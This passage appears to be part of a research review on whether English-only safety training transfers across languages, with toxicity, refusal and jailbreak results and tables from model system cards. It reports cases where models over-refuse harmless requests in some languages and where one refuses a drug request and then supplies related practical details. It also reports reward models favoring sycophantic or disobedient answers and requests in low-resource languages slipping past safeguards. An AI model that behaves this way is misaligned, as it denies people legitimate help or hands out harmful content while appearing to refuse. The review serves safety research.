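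To tell these apart, the researchers changed the opinions in English only. They took statements from English-language party manifestos and used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 3.5 to agree or disagree with them from a left-wing or right-wing position. The correct answer was "agree" as often as "disagree", so a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing. If opinions were separate for each language, only the English answers should have changed.

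The models' opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The researchers tested the models on 239 statements from European voting advice websites, covering eight policy issues. They found no significant differences between languages for Phi and only one for Llama, on expanding the welfare state after right-wing training. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left, as expected for models that started on the left.

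The test found no significant differences, but it could easily have missed modest ones because some issues had as few as 16 statements. The training and test questions also had the same agree-or-disagree format. When the researchers separately asked the models to write opinionated summaries, the summaries moved in the expected directions, but nearly all the models still leaned left, including those with right-wing training. So the new opinions carried over more completely to other languages than to writing summaries.

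This result is closer to a transfer of values than an improvement in summaries is, though English-only training against toxic text and harmful requests tests safety more directly. But if opinions are shared between languages, a developer who wants a model to respect different views in different countries can't simply train each language separately, and someone who trains bad attitudes into a model in English may spread them to every language. The experiment covered only well-resourced Western languages. Weeber and colleagues contrast their result with Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova's 2024 finding that fine-tuning changed cultural values differently across twelve Western and non-Western languages.

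### When reward models learned the wrong preference

Even if a preference carries over perfectly to another language, it may be the wrong preference. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* by training reward models on one kind of instruction and testing them on another, in 69 combinations. In each test, the reward model had to pick which of two responses followed the instruction better, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

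Many of the results look like excellent generalization. For example, after training on Python programming problems, a reward model based on LLaMA 30B picked the better answer to US history questions 84 percent of the time. The researchers then wrote tests in which following instructions no longer went along with features such as sounding helpful or agreeable. When prompts told the model not to do something but mentioned that it would receive 100 dollars for doing it, a reward model trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. Reward models also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and favored responses that repeated common human misconceptions.

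Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a much simpler rule, which was to choose the response that was more predictable to the pretrained model. The reward model made the same choice as this rule on 70 percent of the test examples, but chose the response that followed the instruction on only 66 percent. The researchers suggest that it had learned to recognize a persona, a character with stable traits, that is common in internet text. They tested whether it was relying on predictability itself and found little evidence that it was, so the exact cause remains uncertain. Larger models did better on the ordinary tests but, on average, no better on the specially designed ones. However, all of the models are now old and had between 3 and 30 billion parameters.

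A reward model can fail in these ways and still succeed in other languages. When researchers translate a benchmark, a helpful tone or a longer answer is still associated with quality, so a reward model that relies on such features will score well in Korean too. High accuracy in a new language shows that what the reward model learned is not tied to English words, but not that it learned to judge quality or safety. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to translate tests like the 100-dollar prompts, where superficial features favor the wrong answer.

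Clymer and colleagues found that standard training generalized badly to instructions that required answers in Spanish. This was one of 15 combinations of training and test data they collected on which standard training generalized badly. The best of their alternative methods still did about as badly as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15.

For some combinations, a small change in the training data was enough. Including 6 examples of the target kind among 650 greatly improved accuracy on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A preference for short answers was harder to remove. A reward model trained on pairs in which the better answer was shorter kept this preference even when 10 percent of its training examples contradicted it.

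## English-only training against toxic text and harmful requests

Preference tuning on English examples alone can also reduce toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity, in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tuned six models this way with DPO, and toxicity averaged over 17 languages fell sharply in all six. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that refusals of malicious requests carried over poorly from English to other languages.

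### Toxic text in 17 languages

Each of the 24,576 training examples consisted of the opening of an English text, a non-toxic continuation as the preferred response and a toxic one as the rejected response.

The researchers tested the models on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts per language that tend to draw out toxic text. Some are professional translations from English, and others are handwritten to provoke toxicity specific to a culture. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt. Perspective API, an automatic scorer from Google, then rated each continuation from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader would be to find it toxic.

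The first column of numbers shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations counted as toxic, with a threshold of 0.5. Perplexity measures fluency, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that a separate language model's uncertainty about each next word was about the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely words. The last column gives the share of distinct words, a measure of diversity.

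| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.52 → 0.52 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.57 → 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.51 → 0.43 |

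These percentages are much higher than the share of continuations that were toxic, because one toxic continuation in a set of 25 is enough for the set to count. If every continuation had the same independent risk of being toxic, 46.8 percent would correspond to a risk of about 2.5 percent per continuation, and 3.9 percent to about 0.16 percent.

The larger models improved less, but this may be because of how they were trained rather than their size. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, less than 2 percent of the total, in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they tried both methods on BLOOM 1.7B, it stayed more toxic after training only the added weights than after full training.

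Fluency got worse in every model, and a higher learning rate reduced toxicity further but also raised perplexity further. Part of the measured decline in fluency may come from the test prompts, about 40 percent of which contain toxic words. After an abusive opening, more abuse is the most predictable continuation, so a model that changes the subject gets a worse perplexity score even if its writing is fine. Diversity fell most in Aya-23 and hardly changed in the BLOOM models. BLOOM 7.1B also did about as well as before on multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

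The continuations suggest that the models learned something fairly modest. One prompt is a threat to kill a group of gay people. Before training, mGPT continued the Spanish version with an insult. After training, it closed the quotation and continued with a news report in which an official confirmed the deaths of the young people. This continuation contained no abusive language, but it still described violence and did not include any objection to the threat.

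The choice of languages also limits the result. Li and colleagues could test only languages that Perspective API supports, all of which have a fair amount of text online. The 17 they tested appear to include English, which would leave 16 tests of zero-shot transfer. They did not check separately whether culture-specific toxicity fell as much as translated toxicity, and all the toxicity scores come from Perspective API, an automatic scorer whose workings are not public.

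### Neurons that promote toxic words in several languages

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT at its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process one position in the text at a time. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ_j a_j v_j, where a_j = σ(k_j · x)

Here x is the model's internal representation at that position. Each neuron j has a key vector k_j, which detects a pattern in x, and a value vector v_j, which the neuron adds to the representation when the pattern is present. The function σ keeps the activation a_j close to zero unless x matches the key well. A neuron can therefore work across languages through its key, which can respond to similar content in several languages, and through its value, which can make related words more likely in several languages.

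The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, to tell toxic English comments from harmless ones. It classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly, only slightly better than always answering "harmless", which would have been right about 90 percent of the time. They then picked the 100 value vectors closest to the probe's toxic direction. Of these, 36 belonged to neurons that were active while mGPT continued toxic English prompts.

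Next, the researchers computed which words each of the 36 vectors makes more likely. One promotes words for sex and pornography in English, Malay, Russian, Arabic and other languages. Another promotes words for corruption, fraud and propaganda. The method was rough, and they found no toxic theme for at least ten of the 36.

They then changed the activations directly. Raising the activations of four sex-related neurons made the model continue the harmless opening "I want to" with explicit text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Lowering those of all 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This is good evidence that neurons found using only English data also affect toxic text in other languages.

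Finally, Li and colleagues found that the 36 neurons' average activation on toxic prompts fell in every language after DPO. They concluded that DPO detoxifies many languages at once by suppressing neurons that the languages share.

The experiments do not establish that conclusion. They show that lowering the activations of the 36 neurons by an amount the researchers chose can reduce toxicity, but DPO may have lowered them by much less and worked mainly in other ways. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in four models, using the same number of training pairs. In each original model, they set the activations of the toxic neurons to the values they had after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 percent of DPO's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adjusting 256 toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered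 it to 0.241.

Most of the effect came from small changes spread over a great many neurons. Slightly more than half moved the model away from toxicity, and the rest moved it toward toxicity. These tests were only in English and did not include mGPT. The small changes might also work across languages if models represent toxicity similarly in each, but this is a guess.

Suppressing shared neurons could also make ordinary mentions of gay people rarer in many languages, because some of the 36 vectors promote "gay" or "lesbian" along with "porn". Li and colleagues did not test for this. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods can suppress legitimate dialect and speech about identity.

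### Which languages gained least

In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in its pretraining data. Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Swedish.

Li and colleagues expected training to transfer better to languages that the model represents similarly to English. They measured similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval, using 200 prompts and their translations. For each prompt in Hindi, for example, they checked whether the English prompt with the most similar internal representation was its translation. The share of correct matches, averaged over the model's layers, had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity. In three other models the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.78.

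A correlation of 0.73 means that retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between languages (0.73² ≈ 0.53), but it doesn't show that similar representations cause the transfer. Languages with more pretraining text tend to have better retrieval and may also gain more from English training for other reasons.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, tried to separate these factors by using the same DPO data with newer models and comparing several possible predictors. Similarity between a language's representations and those of English predicted the fall in toxicity for Gemma 2 models but not for Llama 3.1, and in Aya Expanse the more similar languages tended to gain less. The amount of web text in a language was a more consistent predictor, with moderate correlations in every model except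 the Aya ones. Language family, geography and grammar were not reliable predictors. Dutch was among the languages that gained most in mGPT but did poorly in these models.

This is only a partial failure to replicate, because Neplenbroek and colleagues measured similarity differently. They averaged how similar the representations of translated sentences were, without checking whether each sentence was closer to its own translation than to other sentences. Still, retrieval accuracy looks like a rough guide at best.

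### Later tests of detoxification and debiasing

The main result did replicate. The table shows the toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, averaged over prompts and 16 languages other than English. Neplenbroek and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning on the non-toxic continuations from the same dataset, which separates the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

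| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

Training on the good examples alone made every model more toxic. Supervised fine-tuning on about 95,000 harmless comments from news websites also raised toxicity. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO directly lowers the probability of toxic text, which seems to be why it helped. It is less clear why the good examples raised toxicity. Training these chat models to continue plain text may have weakened behavior they learned in earlier post-training, but the researchers did not test this.

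Even DPO made the models worse in some ways outside English. Llama 3.1 answered less often in the language of the prompt, and in one example its continuation of a German prompt was no longer toxic but was also no longer in German. The Aya models kept to the right language but became less fluent. Diversity rose, whereas it had fallen in most of Li and colleagues' models. The toxicity scores counted only continuations in the right language, so the models did not get better scores just by switching to English.

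The toxicity scorer, Perspective API, may also miss more toxic text in other languages than in English. Before training, Aya 23 scored 0.74 for toxicity in English and 0.54 on average in other languages, though the model may really have been more toxic in English.

For social bias, by contrast, fine-tuning worked better than DPO. Neplenbroek and colleagues fine-tuned models on English sentences in which annotators had changed the gender, race or age of the people mentioned, and this reduced stereotyping in other languages in nearly all cases. DPO, which used a much smaller set of 1,100 biased and unbiased answers, clearly helped only the Aya models.

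Two of the three bias tests measure how often a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than its opposite, with 50 percent as the ideal. A model that gets worse at a language also moves toward 50 percent, because it is closer to guessing. Fine-tuning on the altered sentences sharply reduced the models' ability to answer questions, so some of the apparent fairness may come from lost competence.

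Supervised fine-tuning against toxic text can work, but the result can depend on the training language. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 300 neutral rewrites of toxic sentences in a single language, then had them complete toxic sentences in seven languages. Aya Expanse's average toxicity started at 23 out of 100. Training in Spanish lowered it by 10 points and training in German by 9, but training in English raised it by 2 and training in Hindi by almost 10.

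English training raised the toxicity score by 1.4 points even in English. There was no English improvement to carry over to other languages, so the problem wasn't mainly a failure of transfer. The researchers concluded that training in Indo-European languages transfers better, but Hindi is Indo-European and did worst in this model. With 300 examples per language, the particular sentences may matter as much as the language.

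A different approach, knowledge editing, changes selected weights in a model to correct particular behavior. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) reports that edits made with English data mostly failed to protect models against translated attacks. The main exception was Qwen2-7B with one of the editing methods.

### Refusing harmful requests in 12 European languages

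Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a controlled DPO study of refusal training. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a compliant answer as the rejected one. The requests cover 14 categories of harm, from fraud to chemical weapons, and many use tricks such as role play or a claim to be a police officer. Each language has 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test requests, with the same categories in both. Language models generated all the data, but in a manual review of 1,200 examples, every preferred answer was a safe refusal.

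The researchers took two Llama models whose refusals had been removed, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, and trained them on English only, on all 12 languages, or on other mixtures. They concluded that English-only training is not enough to make a model safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm.

The results are more favorable to English-only training than this suggests. The average harmful-response rate over the 12 languages fell from 59.4 to 2.5 percent in the 8B model, and from 67.9 to 5.1 percent in the 70B model. The next table separates the languages that were also in Li and colleagues' toxicity tests ("shared") from those that weren't ("new"). The shared languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish and Czech. The new ones are Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

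| Harmful-response rate | 8B: shared | 8B: new | 70B: shared | 70B: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 3.4% | 23.9% | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| After removal of refusals | 62.0% | 54.0% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| Then trained on English only | 1.9% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 12.3% |
| Then trained on all 12 languages | 1.9% | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

English-only training failed most clearly in the 70B model on the new languages, where the model still gave harmful answers to 19.8 percent of Slovenian requests and 13.5 percent of Slovak ones. Training on all 12 languages reduced these rates to 1.5 and 0.7 percent.

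But the 12-language training set was also 12 times as large, which may explain part of the improvement. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately with the same number of examples. English training led to fewer harmful answers than training in the test language in 7 of the 11 other languages, including Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian. In Latvian, the rate was 6.2 percent after English training and 8.1 percent after Latvian training.

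Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. After training on Latvian alone, the 8B model still gave harmful answers to 35 percent of English requests. English examples may be best at restoring the refusals the original Llama chat model was trained to give. That can't fully explain the results, however, because in the four new languages the 8B model gave harmful answers to only 3.8 percent of requests after English-only training, compared with 23.9 percent for the original chat model. The test requests came from the same generator as the training requests, which probably helped.

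The low rates in the 8B model also came with a loss of quality. After English-only training, it answered only 23 percent of Slovak requests in Slovak, down from 74 percent. Training on all 12 languages cut the share of French requests answered in French from 98 to 22 percent, so English-only data isn't the sole cause. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the request.

An AI judge rated the correctness of the 8B model's answers on ordinary tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, in the six lower-resource languages (the four new ones plus Polish and Czech). The score fell from 2.1 out of 5 before English-only training to 1.1 after it. Every training example ended in a refusal, but the study includes no separate test for over-refusal.

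### Why the two studies reached opposite conclusions

Much of the disagreement arises because Li and colleagues judged success by how far toxicity fell, while Krasnodębska and colleagues focused on the harmful answers that remained. English-only DPO cut harmful answers by 96 percent in the 8B refusal model and 92 percent in the 70B one. In the toxicity experiments, the corresponding reductions were 92 percent for mGPT, 69 percent for Llama 3 and 59 percent for Aya-23. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because each model had 25 chances to fail on each prompt in the toxicity test, but they give no reason to think that refusal transferred worse overall.

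The choice of languages explains more. In the eight languages both studies covered, the 70B refusal model gave harmful answers to only 1.5 percent of requests after English-only training. Nearly all of its serious failures were in languages the toxicity study left out. If Li and colleagues had tested Slovenian, they might have found weaker transfer too.

The tasks themselves may also explain the difference. To avoid toxic text, a model may only have to make certain words less likely, and mGPT has neurons that promote such words in many languages at once. But a harmful request can be polite, like one in RefusEU that asks, in Slovenian, how to fill out a false insurance claim. The model has to recognize the user's intent and then decline instead of helping, and either step could fail in a language it handles less well.

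Researchers have tested parts of this explanation. Li and colleagues' interventions show that toxic text in several languages depends partly on shared neurons, at least in mGPT. Refusal also depends partly on shared neurons. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified neurons that responded to harmful requests in both English and another language. Switching off these neurons in Qwen3-8B raised the average harmful-response rate in languages other than English from 18.1 to 27.6 percent, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 18.4 percent. Languages that shared more of these neurons with English also tended to be safer. So the difference between toxicity and refusal cannot be that only toxicity relies on shared concepts, although refusal may need more of them or stronger ones.

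The claim that refusal is harder because it involves recognizing intent and then switching the response is still conjecture, because none of these studies measured the two steps separately in each language. One result from RefusEU is weak evidence against it. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested their 8B refusal models on RTP-LX, the same benchmark that Li and colleagues used. English-only refusal training cut the rate of harmful continuations over the 12 languages from 18.1 to 1.0 percent. That is a 95 percent reduction, almost the same as the 96 percent reduction for harmful requests. If toxicity were much easier to reduce across languages, we would expect a clearer difference. However, both figures come from a model trained to refuse, which may have just declined to continue toxic text.

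Results can depend as much on the model and test as on the task. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports an experiment in which models received refusal training only in high-resource languages. On translated versions of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Gemma 2 9B then gave harmful answers 1.2 percent of the time and Qwen3-8B 5.9 percent. On MultiJail, another multilingual set, Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.4 percent.

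Cultural differences are another possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced details in translated harmful requests with local ones, such as organizations or events from the relevant country. Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model, failed more often on the local versions (12.2 percent versus 10.1 percent), but most of the other models they tested failed less often.

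A direct test would train one copy of a model against toxic text and another against harmful requests, with equal amounts of English data, and then compare them in the same languages. Those would need to include languages like Slovenian and Latvian, where the refusal results were weakest and Li and colleagues have no toxicity results.

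## Whether safety follows comprehension in released models

One explanation for uneven transfer is that the better a model understands a language, the safer it is in that language. Some results support this. After English-only training, mGPT's toxicity fell most in the languages where it was best at matching sentences to their English translations. The 8B Llama chat model, before researchers removed its refusals, also gave harmful answers much more often in languages like Slovenian and Latvian than in larger European languages.

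If this comprehension hypothesis is correct, the safety gap between languages should close as models improve in the languages they know less well, even if nobody writes a safety example in Swahili. The same would apply to anything else a model only partly understands, such as encoded text.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Suppose a user sends a harmful request in some language. Let c be the probability that the model understands it well enough to give a relevant response. Let s be the probability that, having understood that much, the model recognizes the danger and refuses. Then:

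P(harmful answer) = c(1 − s)

P(safe refusal) = cs

P(irrelevant answer) = 1 − c

If the model understands almost none of a language, c is close to 0 and the model does little harm, because it can't give useful instructions in response to a question it can't read. If it understands the language as well as English, c is close to 1 and s should be about as high as in English, so harm is again low.

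The hypothesis predicts the most harm at intermediate levels of comprehension, where the model understands enough to answer but often misses the danger. In the simplest version, c and s both equal the model's level of comprehension k, which runs from 0 to 1. The probability of a harmful answer is then k(1 − k), which is 0 when k is 0 or 1 and peaks at 25 percent when k is 0.5. A model learning a new language would therefore become more dangerous in that language before becoming safer.

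This assumes that a model learns to answer questions in a language before it can reliably recognize dangerous requests in it, but the order could be different. A model that knows the word for "bomb" but can't follow the rest of the sentence might refuse anyway, so harm would stay low at every level of comprehension. Such a refusal seems less likely for a polite request about a false insurance claim, where no single word is alarming.

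The next table uses invented numbers for 100 harmful requests in each of three languages.

| Invented numbers | Well understood | Partly understood | Barely understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1 | 28 | 7 |
| Safe refusals | 97 | 42 | 3 |
| Irrelevant answers | 2 | 30 | 90 |
| Harmful share of all answers | 1% | 28% | 7% |
| Harmful share of relevant answers | 1% | 40% | 70% |

By the usual harmful-response rate, the model looks four times as safe in the language it barely understands as in the one it partly understands. But it gave relevant responses to only 10 requests in the barely understood language, and 7 of those responses were harmful. The rate is low because the model is bad at the language, so a later version that understands it better could do more harm. The last row can also mislead, because a model may refuse anything that confuses it. Testing it on harmless requests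 in the same language would show whether it does.

### The gap in 2023 and 2024

Early studies found large safety gaps between languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that unsafe requests got past GPT-4's safeguards less than 1 percent of the time in English and 79 percent in low-resource languages. The 79 percent figure counts a request as successful if it worked in any of several languages, so the rate for a single language was lower. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to get around the safeguards.

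These findings fit the dangerous middle of the hypothesis, since GPT-4 evidently understood the requests well enough to answer them. Other early results fit less well. Yong and colleagues list harmlessness scores out of 100 from a 2024 study of ten languages. ChatGPT scored 99.0 in English and 62.6 in Bengali, as expected. But PaLM 2 scored lower in Japanese (70.1, its worst result) than in Bengali (78.1), although far more text is available online in Japanese.

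Vicuna, an open model whose base model was trained mostly on English, scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. If it barely understood Bengali, the hypothesis predicts mostly irrelevant answers, which should do little harm. The Bengali score alone doesn't show whether Vicuna's answers were harmful or whether the scoring penalized nonsense.

### How the gap has changed

Newer models generally have smaller gaps, but some still have one. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 75 prompts in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each other language, from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali. The difference between English and the rest is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0013), but a difference between five answers and eight easily could be. So the test doesn't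 show whether the model was least safe in the languages it understood worst.

Recent open models still differ widely in how much less safe they are outside English, as Neuwinger and colleagues' results for Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen3.5-27B show.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) is unusual in separating harmful, harmless and irrelevant answers. It compares English with four low-resource languages and finds low rates of harmful answers when requests are translated but not otherwise changed. Language clearly affected the mix of answers, partly because models gave more irrelevant or nonsensical answers in some languages than in others. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for languages that a model understands poorly.

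When the researchers combined harmless and irrelevant answers, language no longer had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.089). They concluded that language does not determine whether a response is harmful. That conclusion is too strong, because a p-value of 0.089 is weak evidence of a difference and does not show that there is none. Combining the two groups also counts failures to understand as safe behavior. The share of relevant answers that were harmful would be a better test of the hypothesis.

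### Safety and ability in Claude models

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests, gives safety results for four models in seven languages. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, followed by the percentage of harmless requests on sensitive topics that the model refused.

| Language | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
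|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.40 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.52 / 0.22 | 0.89 / 0.37 |
| French | 1.54 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.59 | 0.28 / 0.54 |
| Russian | 1.96 / 0.06 | 1.05 / 0.21 | 0.41 / 0.46 | 0.39 / 0.35 |
| Arabic | 1.81 / 0.07 | 1.21 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 1.35 | 0.13 / 1.09 |
| Hindi | 2.08 / 0.13 | 1.61 / 0.26 | 0.17 / 1.49 | 0.22 / 1.06 |
| Chinese | 2.66 / 0.14 | 1.61 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.36 / 0.56 |
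| Korean | 2.91 / 0.08 | 1.64 / 0.30 | 0.36 / 0.92 | 0.28 / 0.82 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 fit the hypothesis fairly well. Both gave the fewest harmful answers and refused the fewest harmless requests in English, though Haiku gave equally few harmful answers in French. Doing better on both measures in English suggests they were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as we would expect in the language they understand best.

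The Opus models gave their highest rates of harmful answers in English. In Arabic and Hindi they gave very few, but they also refused harmless requests most often. This looks like extra caution in those languages rather than better comprehension, and Anthropic also suggests that Opus 4.6 balances caution slightly differently between languages. Extra caution doesn't explain the Russian results, because Opus 4.6 gave slightly fewer harmful answers and refused slightly fewer harmless requests in Russian than in English.

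Claude may also differ between languages in ways that have little to do with comprehension. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and responded with more rigor in English and Russian. That analysis covered ordinary conversations, not refusals, but such differences could affect refusals too.

All the safety gaps are small. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.05 points for Opus 4.6's harmful-response rate across all seven languages combined, so the margin for a single language would be roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points. The difference between English and Arabic is therefore probably real, but most of the differences among the other languages may be noise.

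Language made almost no difference in the safety tests reported in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In each of the seven languages tested, the model gave harmful answers to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent of harmful requests and refused less than 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The tests provide little evidence about low-resource languages, however, because all seven have plenty of text online. Anthropic also describes the tests as nearly saturated, meaning that recent models pass almost every item.

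Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives ability scores for two of these models, so their safety can be compared with their ability. The scores come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that professional translators put into 14 languages. Anthropic gives each score as a percentage of the model's English score.

| Model and language | Ability relative to English | Harmful-response rate | Difference from English |
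|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Korean | 96.7% | 2.91% | +1.51 points |
| Sonnet 4.5, Hindi | 96.7% | 2.08% | +0.68 points |
| Haiku 4.5, Korean | 93.3% | 1.64% | +0.64 points |
| Haiku 4.5, Hindi | 92.4% | 1.61% | +0.61 points |

Sonnet 4.5 was equally able in Korean and Hindi, but its safety gap was more than twice as large in Korean. Haiku 4.5 lost about twice as much ability outside English as Sonnet did, but its safety gaps were no larger. Four comparisons near the top of both scales can't refute the hypothesis, but ability didn't predict the size of the safety gap in these models.

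Yoruba would be a better test. Sonnet 4.5's ability score in Yoruba was 79.7 percent of its English score, and Haiku 4.5's was only 52.7 percent. Random guessing on four-option questions would give a relative score of somewhat more than 25 percent, so Haiku seems to understand a little Yoruba. The hypothesis predicts the most harm at this level of comprehension, but Anthropic's safety tests by language don't include Yoruba.

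Comprehension also can't be all that determines safety in languages a model understands well. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports one combined safety rate for the same seven languages. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and to 0.5 percent with the system prompt used on Claude.ai. The model and the languages were the same, so the difference came from the instructions.

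Comparisons between models also suggest that better comprehension does not guarantee safer answers. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0 percent on a knowledge test in 42 languages, ahead of Sonnet 5 at 89.0 percent. But without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 gave harmful answers to only 3.3 percent of harmful requests, a lower rate than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also did worse than Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. It seems to have understood such requests but applied a different standard for what it could provide.

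*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that accept images as well as text, covers ten languages and models from several developers. It also finds that safety doesn't strictly track ability. On average, the models gave harmful answers only slightly more often outside high-resource languages.

### Other explanations for the differences

Developers now do safety training in many languages, so good behavior in a language may come from direct training rather than transfer from English. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cohere trained its Aya 101 model. The company generated example refusals, machine-translated them into 101 languages and fine-tuned the model on them. Human experts judged that this cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78 to 89 percent, but it also reduced general quality somewhat.

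Many developers disclose much less. Anthropic, for example, describes Fable 5.1's training data only in general terms, with no breakdown by language. Developers probably also have the most safety examples in the languages with the most text, which their models understand best. If so, safety would rise with comprehension across languages even if comprehension had no effect on safety.

Better comprehension or more safety training could explain why the gap has shrunk since 2023. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* describes its lower rates as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training.

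Released products may also use guard models, separate models that check requests or answers for harm. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that the guard model PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119. If a guard model blocks a Swahili request, we learn little about whether the main model understood it. Anthropic avoided this problem in its tests of Fable 5.1 by turning off the additional safeguards it uses in production.

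The judge that scores the answers may also be weaker in some languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study of 28 languages in which models used as judges had trouble with harm that depends on context, such as subtle bias. A judge that misses harm in Swahili makes the tested model look safer than it is. False alarms make a model look less safe, and they distort results most when harm is rare. In the Llama 3.1 test, a guard model with only 1 billion parameters scored the answers. If it wrongly flagged 7 percent of harmless Tagalog answers, that alone could account for the entire Tagalog result.

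*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that models produce such unstable text in languages they handle poorly that tests often confuse safety failures with basic grammatical errors. It also argues that tests built around refusal miss cases where a model goes along with a user's dangerous premise. A model could therefore refuse well in Bengali and still be unsafe in longer conversations.

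Peppin and colleagues warn that safety prompts may lose their harmful intent or become meaningless when translated. A model may then look safe because it gave a helpful and harmless answer to a prompt that was no longer harmful. It may also seem not to understand the language when its answer is irrelevant only because the prompt was meaningless. Both problems should be worst in low-resource languages, where translation systems are weakest.

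In the Llama 3.1 test, the researchers checked for bad translation by keeping only prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed. That changed the rates by at most 2.4 points, so it probably doesn't explain most of the gap, although two systems can make the same mistake.

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found that many relied entirely on automatic translation. About 90 percent of the datasets included at least one language from the best-resourced group, while fewer than 8 percent included any from the group with almost no digital text. Researchers therefore have the least evidence about languages that models barely understand, where the hypothesis makes one of its more surprising predictions.

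### What a controlled test would need

To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to vary comprehension while keeping safety training fixed. They could start with an open base model whose training data they can inspect, make several copies, and train each on a different amount of ordinary Swahili text. Each copy would then get the same safety training in English. A matching set of copies would get an equal amount of ordinary English chat training instead.

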